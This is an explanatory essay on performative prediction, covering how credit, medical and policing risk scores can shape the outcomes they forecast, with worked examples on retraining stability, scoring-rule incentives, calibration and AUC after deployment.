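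"Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?" argues that lenders checked applicants less carefully when they expected to sell the loan. The economists Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman reply that lenders had their own rule of looking harder at applicants who scored below 620, whether or not they planned to sell the loan. On either account, lenders treated people with almost the same score differently, and the score became a worse guide to risk because lenders relied on it.

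Rajan, Seru and Vig found the same problem across the whole subprime market in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015). Investors who bought mortgages saw the borrower's score and a few other figures, but not what a loan officer might have learned about how secure the borrower's job was. As lenders sold more of their loans, they had less reason to collect such information. The people who got loans at any given score became riskier as a group, although nobody's own risk had changed. As the Lucas critique would predict, a default model fitted to the years when lenders sold few loans later predicted too few defaults, especially among borrowers for whom a loan officer's knowledge would have mattered most. Falling house prices also raised defaults, but that explains less well why the errors were concentrated among these borrowers.

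### How large is the self-fulfilling part?

For ordinary consumer loans, the effect appears to be real but small. In the United States, cardholders with the worst scores pay about 15 percentage points more interest than those with the best, which is half the difference tested in Mexico. If Americans respond in the same way, the higher rate adds a little over one percentage point to the default rate of the cardholders with the worst scores over two years. The 13% to 21% that Karlan and Zinman attribute to loan terms is a larger figure, but it comes from a lender charging around 200% a year, and only part of any borrower's rate depends on her score.

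The effect through employment is probably smaller still for most people. If a bad record keeps about 3 in 100 people out of work, as in Sweden, and losing a job raises default by 7.6 points, as in Mexico, the record adds about 0.2 points to the group's default rate. Nearly all of that increase falls on the few who are kept out of work, who are seriously harmed.

Borrowers with large debts relative to their incomes should be the most exposed, because the Mexican results suggest that default depends on how much more borrowers pay at a higher rate. Firms with rating triggers could be far more exposed, but the evidence for that comes mainly from a model. We know least about people whom lenders turn away. Neither the South African nor the Mexican experiment included them, and the studies of erased records suggest that a low score prevents some of them from defaulting.

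## What does the mathematics of performative prediction show?

To allow for a score's effect on the people it describes, Perdomo and colleagues changed one term in the standard mathematics of machine learning.

In the standard version, an analyst chooses a model, described by a list of numbers θ (how much weight to give income, missed payments and so on). Each person's features and outcome come from a distribution D, which stays the same whatever the analyst does. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how wrong a prediction was, and the analyst looks for the θ with the lowest average loss on D. Perdomo and colleagues replaced D with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying θ. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

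PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

Z is one person's features and outcome, and E means the average. The model now both makes the predictions and affects what happens to people.

A hypothetical lender gives everyone in a group of similar borrowers the same score, p, and charges them more the higher it is. The share who default is 0.3 + 0.5p. If the lender scored them at 0, 30% would default, and if it scored them at 100%, the high rates would raise that to 80%. The slope of 0.5 makes the effects easier to see, but it is much steeper than the evidence supports for ordinary loans. The Mexican credit card experiment implies a slope of about 0.08 if a lender adds one percentage point of interest for each percentage point of risk.

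### Retraining until nothing changes

Suppose the lender's oldest records come from a time when it charged everyone its lowest rate, and 30% of borrowers defaulted. It sets the score at 30% and raises its rates to match, and 45% default. It then refits the score to 45% and raises its rates again, and 52.5% default. The next three scores are 52.5%, 56.25% and 58.1%. Each score is lower than the default rate that follows it, but the gap between the score and 60% halves with each refit. At a score of 60%, 60% of borrowers default, so refitting changes nothing.

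A model is performatively stable if it best fits the data its own deployment produces. The lender's score of 60% is both stable and calibrated.

Economists knew in the 1950s that there should often be a forecast that comes true even after it is published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered Morgenstern's claim that publishing a forecast must make it wrong. Their argument can be shown on a square graph, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, where the diagonal marks the forecasts that come true. If the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes, the curve must meet the diagonal at least once.

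Their argument doesn't explain how anyone would find that forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved that ordinary retraining finds it, and that there is only one such point to find, if

ε < γ/β

| Symbol | What it measures | Value for the lender, with squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| ε (sensitivity) | How far the data can move when the model changes by one unit | 0.5 |
| γ (strong convexity) | How sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of its lowest point | 2 |
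| β (smoothness) | How quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes | 2 |

The theorem uses the "earth mover's distance" to measure how far the data move. This distance treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures how much earth has to move, and how far, to turn one pile into the other. If 5 borrowers in every 100 move from repaying to defaulting when the lender raises its score by 10 points, ε is 0.5. Squared loss is (y − p)², where y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − y), which changes by 2 when either p or y changes by 1, so γ and β are both 2.

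The proof follows one round of retraining. If two deployed models differ by a distance d, their data differ by at most εd. That difference can change the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεd/γ. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less. For the lender this factor is 0.5, so the gap halves each round and is under one percentage point after five rounds.

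The theorem also covers scores that lead to fewer of the outcomes they predict. Suppose a school gives more support to students with higher dropout risk scores, and the share who drop out at a score of p is 0.9 − 0.5p. With retraining, the score now alternates above and below 60%, going from 90% to 45%, 67.5% and 56.25%, but it still settles at 60%.

### When retraining never settles

The hospital described earlier, which phones patients if they score at least 20%, has no stable score. If it retrains after every round, the score will alternate between 18%, the readmission rate with calls, and 30%, the rate without them. Perdomo and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the outcome is certain if the score is below one half and impossible otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1. In both cases a tiny change in the score can cause a large change in the outcome, so no finite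 ε describes the response.

Retraining can also fail when people respond only slightly, if the loss is not strongly convex. In ordinary machine learning, such a loss mostly just slows training. Perdomo and colleagues consider a loss that is a straight line in θ. A straight line is always lowest at one end of the permitted range, so a very small shift in the data can move the best model from one end to the other. In their example, retraining goes back and forth forever, however small ε is.

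Retraining on data from earlier rounds, as well as the latest, can help a lender reach a stable model. Suppose the outcome occurs with probability 1 − p when the lender predicts p. Then ε is 1, just too high for the theorem, and a lender that starts by predicting 0 and uses only its latest records will alternate between 1 and 0. If it pools the records from the first two rounds, it predicts 0.5, which is stable. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that using data from earlier deployments reaches a stable model in a wider range of problems and can do so faster.

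Neural networks break the theorem's conditions in another way, because their loss is not convex in the parameters θ. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions instead of its parameters. The loss then only needs to be convex in the predictions, as squared loss is. The assumption is also more realistic, since borrowers see the rate they are offered, not the model's weights.

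### The score with the smallest error

A stable model is the best fit to the data that its use produces, but another model would produce different data and might have a lower loss on that data. A model's performative risk is its loss on the data its own use produces, and a model with the lowest performative risk is performatively optimal.

For the lender, write q for the share who default. The average squared loss is

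q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2qp + p²

Putting in q = 0.3 + 0.5p, the p² terms cancel and leave

PR(p) = 0.3 − 0.1p

The loss keeps falling as the score rises, so the optimal score is 100%. At that score, 80% of borrowers default, so the score is 20 percentage points too high, but its loss is still lower than that of the calibrated score.

Average squared loss has two parts. One is (q − p)², the squared difference between the true probability of default, q, and the score, p. The other is q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is even for someone who knows q. This second part is largest when half the borrowers default and falls to zero when all or none do.

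| Score | Share who default | Unpredictability, q(1 − q) | Error, (q − p)² | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 45% | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0.27 |
| 60% (stable) | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 100% (optimal) | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Raising the predicted default rate from 60% to 100% adds 0.04 to the loss through error but removes 0.08 by making borrowers easier to predict. The usual measure of accuracy therefore improves, even though 20 more borrowers in every 100 default.

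The optimal score can also reduce defaults. If the share who default were 0.2 + 0.5p, the stable score would be 40%, the optimal score would be 0, and only 20% would default. Moving the outcome rate away from 50% improves a score's measured accuracy, whether the outcome is good or bad. For the hospital, the optimal score is exactly 20%, because the hospital then phones everyone and only 18% return. For the school, the optimal score is 57.5%, while the stable score is 60%. The optimal score slightly understates the risk, so the school gives less support and 61.25% of the students drop out.

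In Perdomo and colleagues' example, the optimal model drives two groups apart. Suppose 30% of one group and 70% of the other would default if everyone had a score of 50%, and a group's default rate rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point its score rises. The stable scores are 25% and 75%, and both are calibrated. The optimal scores are about 17% and 83%, and they lead to actual default rates of about 23% and 77%.

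The stable and optimal models can be further apart when people respond more strongly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when the data change by one unit. For the lender, L is 1, so the limit is 50 points. The actual distance is 40. With the slope of 0.08 from the Mexican experiment, the limit is 8 points. The stable score would be 32.6% and the optimal one 31.0%, so a lender would gain almost nothing by steering its borrowers.

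Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce a model's loss after deployment. "Learning" means fitting the current data better, and "steering" means changing people so that their data are easier to fit. Suppose the lender uses a score of 60% and considers switching to 100%. On current records, the new score has a higher loss, 0.40 against 0.24. But deploying it changes the borrowers, and the loss falls to 0.20.

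A lender that only refits its score to its latest records will therefore never find the optimal score. The lender can check that a model is stable by refitting it and seeing whether it changes, but to check that a model is optimal, it has to know how people would respond to models it has never used. A lender that instead tries several scores on real borrowers and keeps whichever makes the smallest errors could steer borrowers without meaning to. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition among the pressures that might select for predictions that steer outcomes.

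Even a lender that wants the optimal score may have trouble finding it through small improvements. If the slope is between 0.5 and 1, retraining still converges, but the graph of performative risk is shaped like a hill, with a low point at each end. A lender that starts on the wrong side of the hill and reduces performative risk step by step will reach the worse of the two low points.

### Paying forecasters to be accurate

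Statisticians use proper scoring rules to reward honest forecasts. Under such a rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance expects to score best by reporting 60%. Squared loss is one example, where a lower loss means a better score. If the chance is fixed at 60%, reporting a probability p gives an average loss of 0.24 + (p − 0.6)², which is lowest at p = 0.6.

This depends on the forecast having no influence. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it is public. For the lender, only 60% is honest, but a company that supplied the score and was paid more for smaller squared errors would earn the most by reporting 100%. They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem for some responses, and that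 if the response varies smoothly and at random, the forecast that earns the most is almost never honest.

Under squared loss with two outcomes and a straight-line response, the best-paid forecast differs from the true probability by at most half the slope. For the lender, that limit is 25 points, and the actual error is 20. With two outcomes, someone who knows a limit on the slope can design a proper scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. However, such a rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a forecaster might be paid vastly more for precision near two thirds than near one half. With three or more outcomes, such as repaying on time, repaying late and defaulting, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

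Retraining avoids the problem because each round treats the latest default rate as fixed and picks the score that best fits it. When the scores stop changing under a strictly proper scoring rule, the forecast matches the default rate that occurs when it is used. An institution that wants an accurate forecast is therefore better off retraining than searching for the score with the lowest loss after deployment.

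Another remedy is to fine dishonest forecasters. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit with an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the forecast and the true probability. In the lender's case, a penalty equal to the squared distance from 60% would lower the report that pays the forecaster most from 100% to 65%. But the penalty assumes, as Chan acknowledges, that the true probability is already known, and an auditor who knew it would have little need for the forecast.

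A forecaster can also steer the outcome when she predicts what would happen under each of several choices. Hudson's example can be adapted to two treatments, one with a 50% chance of recovery and the other with a 25% chance, where the doctor chooses whichever has the better forecast. If a forecaster paid by a logarithmic rule reports both chances honestly, the doctor picks the first treatment and her expected score is −0.69. If she instead says that the first treatment works only 20% of the time and reports the second honestly, the doctor picks the second. Her expected score rises to −0.56, while the patient's chance of recovery falls from 50% to 25%.

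Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and pay each by how much she beats the others. Making the result easier to predict then helps her rivals as much as it helps her. Hudson proves that, with a suitable rule for choosing between their forecasts, the decision-maker takes the best action. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption for companies that sell risk scores.

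### When only the outcome responds

A general D(θ) allows almost any response, so finding the optimal model can mean trying every model. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) studies a narrower case that is easier to solve. In outcome performativity, a person's score can change her outcome but not her features. A school's warning that a student may not graduate can affect whether she graduates, but it can't change the test results that led to the warning. This definition excludes strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better score.

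Only the function p*(x, ŷ) matters in this case. It gives the probability of the outcome for someone with features x who gets the prediction or decision ŷ. The lender's function is 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the score. Someone who knows this function can choose a score to suit any purpose. A score of 100% minimizes squared loss, a score of 0% minimizes defaults, and a score of 60%, the solution to p = 0.3 + 0.5p, is calibrated.

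For real people p* may be far too complicated to learn. Kim and Perdomo prove that a simpler model, which they call a performative omnipredictor, can often replace it. The user first chooses a set of decision rules to compare against and lists the losses that might matter, which can cover both forecasting accurately and steering people towards a good outcome. For every loss on the list, acting as if the omnipredictor were true does almost as well as the best of those rules. The omnipredictor's size depends on how complicated the losses and rules are, how many decisions are possible and how small a shortfall the user will accept, but not on how complicated people are.

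This is useful because an institution's aims can change after it has built a score. A school district could first forecast graduation for its budget and later use the same model to decide whom to tutor. With an ordinary score, it would have to start again, because a forecast of who will graduate under the current policy doesn't show who would benefit from a new one.

Kim and Perdomo's method for learning an omnipredictor needs data in which someone assigned the decisions at random. Once the lender's score has settled at 60%, its records contain only borrowers who scored 60%, of whom 60% defaulted. Those records fit 0.3 + 0.5p, but they fit a constant 0.6 equally well, so the lender can't tell whether the score affects defaults. If it gave a random half of its borrowers a score of 50% and priced their loans to match, 55% of them would default, which would reveal the slope. Lenders can randomize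 interest rates, as the South African and Mexican experiments did, but a court can't easily randomize who goes to prison.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that an analyst can sometimes estimate the effects of past predictions without randomisation if the predictions came in a few separate categories, or if the formula behind them was complicated enough compared with the real pattern. Their guarantees don't hold when each person's score is a smooth, fixed function of her features, as many risk scores are. The analyst also needs a record of the score each person had at the time.

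Outcome performativity also assumes that a student's result depends only on her own score. If a school has 20 tutoring places and 50 students who need them, raising one student's score may mean another loses her place. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that Kim and Perdomo's model leaves out this kind of effect.

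### Measuring the power to steer

A lender can steer borrowers only as far as they will move. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed a measure of this in 2022, which they also called performative power. Van Basshuysen uses the term for the influence of a prediction, whereas their version applies to a firm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define it as

P = the largest value, over the actions f open to the firm, of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] across people u

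Here z(u) is what happens to person u now, z_f(u) is what would happen to her if the firm took action f, and "dist" is the difference between them. If the invented lender currently scores everyone at 60%, the largest change it can make is to score them at 0%, which prevents 30 defaults in every 100 loans, so its performative power over default is 0.3. If a regulator let it move the score by only 10 points, its power would fall to 0.05.

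Because P is the largest effect of any permitted action, an experiment that tests a single action gives a minimum for P. In Mexico, cutting interest from 45% to 15% reduced default by 2.5 percentage points, so a bank that charged everyone in that experiment 45% would have had performative power over default of at least 0.025. In online search, researchers used a browser extension to rearrange results at random and found that consistently moving the top result down could change its traffic by as much as 66%.

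Competition reduces this power. Hardt and colleagues analysed a simple model in which a monopoly has the most power and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none, because people can switch freely between them. Few borrowers can switch lenders that easily.

### What real populations do differently

The framework describes a population by its distribution map, which specifies how people would respond to every possible model. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has collected one from the real world. An institution would have to deploy many models and wait for the results of each, which would be expensive and sometimes unethical. Most researchers instead take an existing dataset and add an invented response. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, used real credit records with simulated applicants who altered features such as their number of credit lines. Researchers can use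 experiments like this to check the mathematics, but they choose the strength of the response themselves.

The assumption of smooth responses is doubtful wherever institutions use cutoffs, as American mortgage lenders did at a credit score of 620. The theorem can still hold if people's scores are well spread out, because a small change in the model then moves few people across the cutoff. It fails when many people have nearly the same score, as the hospital's patients do. A cutoff can also make more than one score calibrated, as with the lender whose borrowers default at 10% or 14% depending on their rate.

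Standard models of gaming also produce jumps, because everyone in them calculates perfectly and does exactly enough to pass. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that stable points in these models can disappear if even a small share of people don't respond strategically. Assuming that people respond with some error makes the modelled behaviour smoother and more believable.

The basic framework also assumes that the population's response depends only on the model currently deployed. If a lender deploys the same model in 2020 and 2030, D(θ) has to be the same both times, whatever the lender did in between. Real borrowers may take years to respond to a new score, and the formula has no term for how long the lender must wait before refitting the model.

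Later work adds memory by letting the new distribution depend on the previous one. Suppose that only a fifth of the invented lender's borrowers respond in any year and the rest default at the previous year's rate. If the lender refits its score every year, the score's distance from 60% shrinks by only a tenth each time. The score would take 33 years to come within one point of 60%, compared with five if everyone responded at once. Short trials would also understate the harm. If the lender raised its score from 60% to 100%, defaults would rise to 64% in the first year, which is only a fifth of the eventual increase.

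Kehrenberg and colleagues describe conditions under which retraining still converges in a population with memory. These conditions require the effects of the past to fade, but some effects of a bad score may last much longer than the score. A borrower who defaults because her rate was too high has the default on her record for years, even if she gets a better score the following spring.

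## Can a score be well calibrated because it caused the outcome?

It can. Suppose a lender charges a high rate to anyone it scores above 30% and a low rate to everyone else, and that a group of borrowers defaults 20% of the time at the low rate and 40% of the time at the high rate. Either 20% or 40% would then be a calibrated score for the group, as 10% and 14% both were in the earlier loan example, because each score leads the lender to charge the rate at which that share of the group defaults. But if the score is 40%, the high rate causes half the defaults.

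The lender's final score can depend on the estimate it happens to start with. If it first estimates a 29% default rate for these borrowers, it charges the low rate, 20% of them default, and it refits the score to 20%. If it first estimates 31%, it charges the high rate, 40% default, and it refits the score to 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the outcome of repeated refitting depends on contingent facts such as the starting point.

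### When no score is correct

Now suppose a hospital treats every patient it scores above 30%. Its patients have a 50% risk of a complication without treatment and a 10% risk with it. If the hospital scores them at 50%, it treats them and 10% have the complication. If it scores them at 10%, it doesn't treat them and 50% have it. No other score would be well calibrated either, because any score above 30% leads to a 10% complication rate and any score of 30% or below leads to a 50% rate.

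Scores of 50% and 10% are both wrong by 40 points, but the hospital has no reason to regret the first error. The 50% score is too high because the treatment works. When the score is 10%, which is too low, 40 more patients in every 100 have the complication.

The lender has two calibrated scores and the hospital has none because outcomes jump in opposite directions at the cutoff. If the response is purely self-fulfilling, meaning the outcome only becomes more common as the score rises, there is always at least one calibrated score, even if the response has jumps, and there may be several. If the response is purely self-defeating, meaning the outcome only becomes less common as the score rises, there is at most one calibrated score, and a jump can leave none.

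### The argument of 1954

The economists who answered Morgenstern assumed there were no jumps. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps to herself, from public ones, which can change events. They asked whether a forecaster who could make a correct private prediction could also make a correct public one. In their model of a commodity market, suppliers' price expectations depend on a published forecast.

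Take an invented wheat market in which next year's price will be $12 minus half the price that farmers expect, because farmers who expect a high price plant more. Last year's price was $6. Without a forecast, farmers expect $6 again, so the price will be $9, and an economist who knows all this can correctly predict $9 in private. If she publishes that forecast and farmers believe it, they plant more and the price is only $7.50. But she can allow for their reaction by solving

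P = 12 − 0.5P

which gives $8. If she publishes $8, the price will be $8.

If the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast and stays within the same fixed limits, at least one forecast will match the outcome it produces. On a square graph of outcome against forecast, the curve must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. In 1954, Herbert Simon applied this reasoning to elections. Publishing a poll may lead voters to join the winning side or rally to the losing one, but there is still a result that the pollster could publish and see confirmed. For forecasts of several things at once, such as the prices of many crops, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology.

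Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events was making a correct private prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that in their model the public forecaster also has to know how much people will believe her. If the wheat farmers give equal weight to the forecast and to last year's price, the correct public forecast is $8.40, and publishing $8 leads to a price of $8.50. So a correct forecast may exist even if no one can find it.

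Palacio-Vera's own model has two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and trusts the forecast, a public forecast can be correct even when a private one can't, because people do whatever the forecast leads them to expect of each other.

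According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics, including Henshel in 1995, concluded that the 1954 argument rarely applies because people's reactions lack the continuity it assumes. This objection seems weaker for elections than for risk scores. Each voter either votes or stays home, but voters change their minds at different points, so the total shifts gradually. When a hospital applies one cutoff to everybody, its decisions all change at the same score.

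In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled an economy under uncertainty and found another limit. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Randomising around the cutoff

The hospital could make its score calibrated by assigning it partly at random. Suppose it gives a random half of these patients a score of 30% and the other half 30.1%, and treats only those scored 30.1%. The complication occurs in 50% of the untreated patients and 10% of the treated ones, or 30% overall. An analyst who groups similar scores, as is usual when checking calibration, will find that about 30% of the patients with scores near 30% have the complication.

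*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always do something like this, however abruptly outcomes respond, as long as the scores affect people's outcomes and not their features. She doesn't need to know the response in advance. She makes predictions one at a time, each time picking a forecast around which her past overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In the hospital, forecasts below the cutoff turn out too low and forecasts above it turn out too high, so her forecasts move back and forth across 30%. Her final rule picks one of her earlier rules at random for each new patient. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of predictions, so halving it takes four times as many.

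This method finds a calibrated forecast, which the 1954 papers did not do. It can also achieve multicalibration, which means calibration within many groups (such as the old, the young and smokers) as well as overall.

But half of the hospital's patients now go without a treatment that works. If the hospital scored them all at 50% instead, its score would be badly calibrated and 20 fewer patients in every 100 would have the complication.

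A calibrated forecast can also be the least accurate one. In Perdomo's example, the true chance of an outcome is one percentage point above the score for scores up to 50%, and one point below it for higher scores. No single score is correct, but a random mixture of 50% and a score very slightly above it is calibrated. Its average squared loss is 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Always predicting 0% or always predicting 100% would have a loss of only 0.01. Someone who saw only the calibrated forecasts and the outcomes might think the forecaster was, in Perdomo's words, "a great predictor" with no influence on events.

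### A harmful decision that improves the ranking

Ranking accuracy can mislead a hospital too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise giving it to fewer people, and the centre decides to keep it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours get lower scores, so they lose the treatment. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has taken the treatment away from the patients it helped.

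Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it gives them all radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, the first group would do just as well, but only 20 of the second group would survive. Once the centre uses the score to withhold radiotherapy from the second group, 20 more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The score now better separates the patients who die from those who survive, because the patients with the worse outlook do even worse.

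Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a score self-fulfilling if its AUC rises or stays the same after deployment. A self-fulfilling prediction is ordinarily one that helps to cause its outcome, but AUC measures only how well a score ranks people. The centre estimated a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 20% survived, so the estimate for them became less accurate while the score's AUC improved. The AUC definition also includes deployments that change nothing and some that help. If a hospital gives a scarce new drug to the patients with the best outlook and they do even better, the score's AUC rises and nobody is worse off.

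Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that when a hospital treats only patients with a high predicted chance of a good outcome, and the treatment doesn't make that outcome less likely for any group, the AUC can't fall. This is true however well or badly the score ranked patients beforehand. The hospital therefore also needs to know whom it used to treat before it can tell whether a rise in AUC is good news. They set out eight possibilities, all for a hospital that now treats only patients with high scores.

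| Outcome that the score predicts | Treated before deployment | AUC after deployment | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Everyone | Higher | Harmful |
| Good, such as survival | Everyone | Lower | Beneficial |
| Good, such as survival | No one | Higher | Beneficial |
| Good, such as survival | No one | Lower | Harmful |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Everyone | Higher | Beneficial |
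| Bad, such as a heart attack | Everyone | Lower | Harmful |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | No one | Higher | Harmful |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | No one | Lower | Beneficial |

In each row, treatment changes for only one of two groups, and the AUC rises if the gap between their outcomes widens. The cancer centre, in the first row, stopped treating the patients with low scores, so a wider gap means those patients did worse.

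The last row describes preventive medicine that works. Suppose 100 patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk. A hospital that had treated neither group starts giving the first group a drug that halves their risk. The patients have 15 fewer heart attacks, and the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. If the hospital took the lower AUC as a sign that the score had stopped working, it might withdraw the score even though it was preventing heart attacks.

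Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated the change in AUC for many combinations of patient groups and treatment effects. In their appendix, the treatment multiplied one group's odds of the outcome by between 0.4 and 2.5. Among the combinations in which treatment helped on average, some harmful deployments raised the AUC by more than 0.1. This didn't require extreme treatment effects, or effects that differed greatly between groups. The researchers chose the combinations, so the results show that such harm is possible, but not how often it happens in hospitals.

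The table applies only if the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and many hospitals will have treated only some patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using it to look for harm from scores that hospitals have already deployed without a proper test, and advise against relying on it for new scores.

### Calibrated before and after deployment

A calibration check would have caught the cancer centre's mistake, because only 20% of the patients it gave a 40% chance of survival survived. More generally, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a score is calibrated on records from before its deployment and is still calibrated afterwards, then for each kind of patient either the treatment didn't change or the change didn't affect the outcome. They conclude that such a score is no use for deciding on treatment.

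The proof is short. For patients with features x, write μ₀(x) for the share who had the outcome before deployment and μ₁(x) for the share who had it afterwards. Write π₀(x) and π₁(x) for the shares who received the treatment, and τ(x) for the treatment's effect on the chance of the outcome. Then

μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) = (π₁(x) − π₀(x)) × τ(x)

If the score matches the outcomes both before and after, the left side is zero, so one of the two factors on the right must also be zero. Neither is zero for the patients with fast-growing tumours. Their treated share falls from 1 to 0, and radiotherapy adds 20 percentage points to their survival, so their survival falls by 20 points and a fixed score cannot match their outcomes both before and after.

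The theorem assumes that there are only two kinds of patient and that their proportions don't change. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one. It now treats only patients with scores above a cutoff, which means only one of the two kinds, so the two kinds must have different scores. The proof depends on this difference because calibration is a property of the whole group of patients with the same score. If only one kind of patient has a score of 40%, calibration means that 40% of that kind have the outcome.

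Patients with the same score can respond differently to the same treatment. Suppose a hospital scores 200 patients at 40%, and half of them carry a gene variant that the score ignores. The hospital treats all 200, which cuts the risk from 40% to 20% for carriers and raises it from 40% to 60% for the others. As a result, 20 carriers and 60 non-carriers have the outcome, which is 80 out of 200, or still 40%. The score is calibrated before and after, even though the treatment changed every patient's risk. If the hospital tested for the variant and treated only carriers, 60 patients would have the outcome instead of 80.

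A weaker version of the theorem still holds despite this example. If the mix of patients doesn't change and the score is calibrated before and after it is introduced, the share of patients with the outcome stays the same at every score. Any patients who benefit are balanced by others with the same score who do worse. So if a hospital introduces a score to reduce complications and finds it perfectly calibrated before and after, it can conclude that the score hasn't reduced their total number.

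Even the weaker version fails if the mix of people changes. Suppose a lender scores 100 borrowers at 20%, but half have a 10% risk of default and half have a 30% risk. The lender then raises everyone's interest rate. The riskier half find a better offer elsewhere and leave, and the higher rate raises the others' risk from 10% to 20%. The score is still calibrated for the borrowers who stayed, even though the lender doubled their risk.

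Real calibration checks are also imprecise. Among 100 patients with a score of 40%, the number who have the outcome will often vary between 35 and 45 by chance. A hospital couldn't tell from a group of that size whether the treatment or luck caused a five-point fall.

### Refitting a score to the harm it caused

The lender that scored its borrowers at 40% had a calibrated score that caused defaults. This is consistent with the theorem because the score was calibrated only after deployment. When the same borrowers paid the low rate, 20% of them defaulted. The theorem applies to a fixed score, but a lender that retrains gets a new score each time, and that score only has to match the latest records.

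The cancer centre could reach the same position in three steps.

| Stage | Score for patients with fast-growing tumours | Share who survive six months | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the centre uses the score | 40% | 40% | Yes | 0.60 |
| After it starts to use the score | 40% | 20% | No | 0.71 |
| After it refits the score | 20% | 20% | Yes | 0.71 |

Only the middle row contains any warning. If the centre's analysts attribute the fall in survival to ordinary drift, they will refit the score to the new records. The refitted score is performatively stable. It puts these patients even further below the cutoff, so they still get no radiotherapy, and 20% of them survive instead of 40%.

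If the centre later compares the years just before and just after its latest refit, it will find that a score of 20% was calibrated in both periods. It can correctly infer that the latest refit did no harm, but the comparison leaves out the original decision to stop treating these patients. The centre can find the harm from that decision only by using records from before it had any score. A bank that has relied on credit scores for decades may have no such records.

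*Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* argues that "accurate prediction" is ambiguous when a prediction can affect the outcome. A patient with a fast-growing tumour has a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and a 20% chance without it, so which prediction is accurate depends on the treatment. Calibration compares the score with survival under the treatment the centre chose.

### Why the error stays hidden

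When a bad prediction fails to come true, someone normally investigates. King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a self-fulfilling prediction prevents this by causing the outcome it predicts, and they call the result "errors without error signals".

They imagine police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high. A software bug has made the predictions random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas. They record more crime there because more of them are present to notice it, so after a month the predictions look good and the captain has no reason to suspect a problem. Another captain changes which officers patrol those areas, but not how many, and finds that the predictions don't match the crime figures. A third sends officers away from the predicted areas to spare them stress. The remaining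 officers record less crime there, so the predictions look wrong to her too.

The first captain may have changed only the records, not the amount of crime. King and Mertens illustrate the difference with a teacher who expects a student to do well. She may set him harder work, so that he learns more, or she may mark his essays more generously. Better measurement would expose the generous marking, but it wouldn't help with the lender or the cancer centre, because the borrowers really do default and the patients die.

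King and Mertens think most such errors begin when people wrongly treat something as outside their influence. A credit bureau can say it only estimated the risk, and a lender can say it only responded to the estimate, so neither expects to be held responsible for the default. Separating the people who build a model from the people who use it makes this worse. King and Mertens quote a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends this separation.

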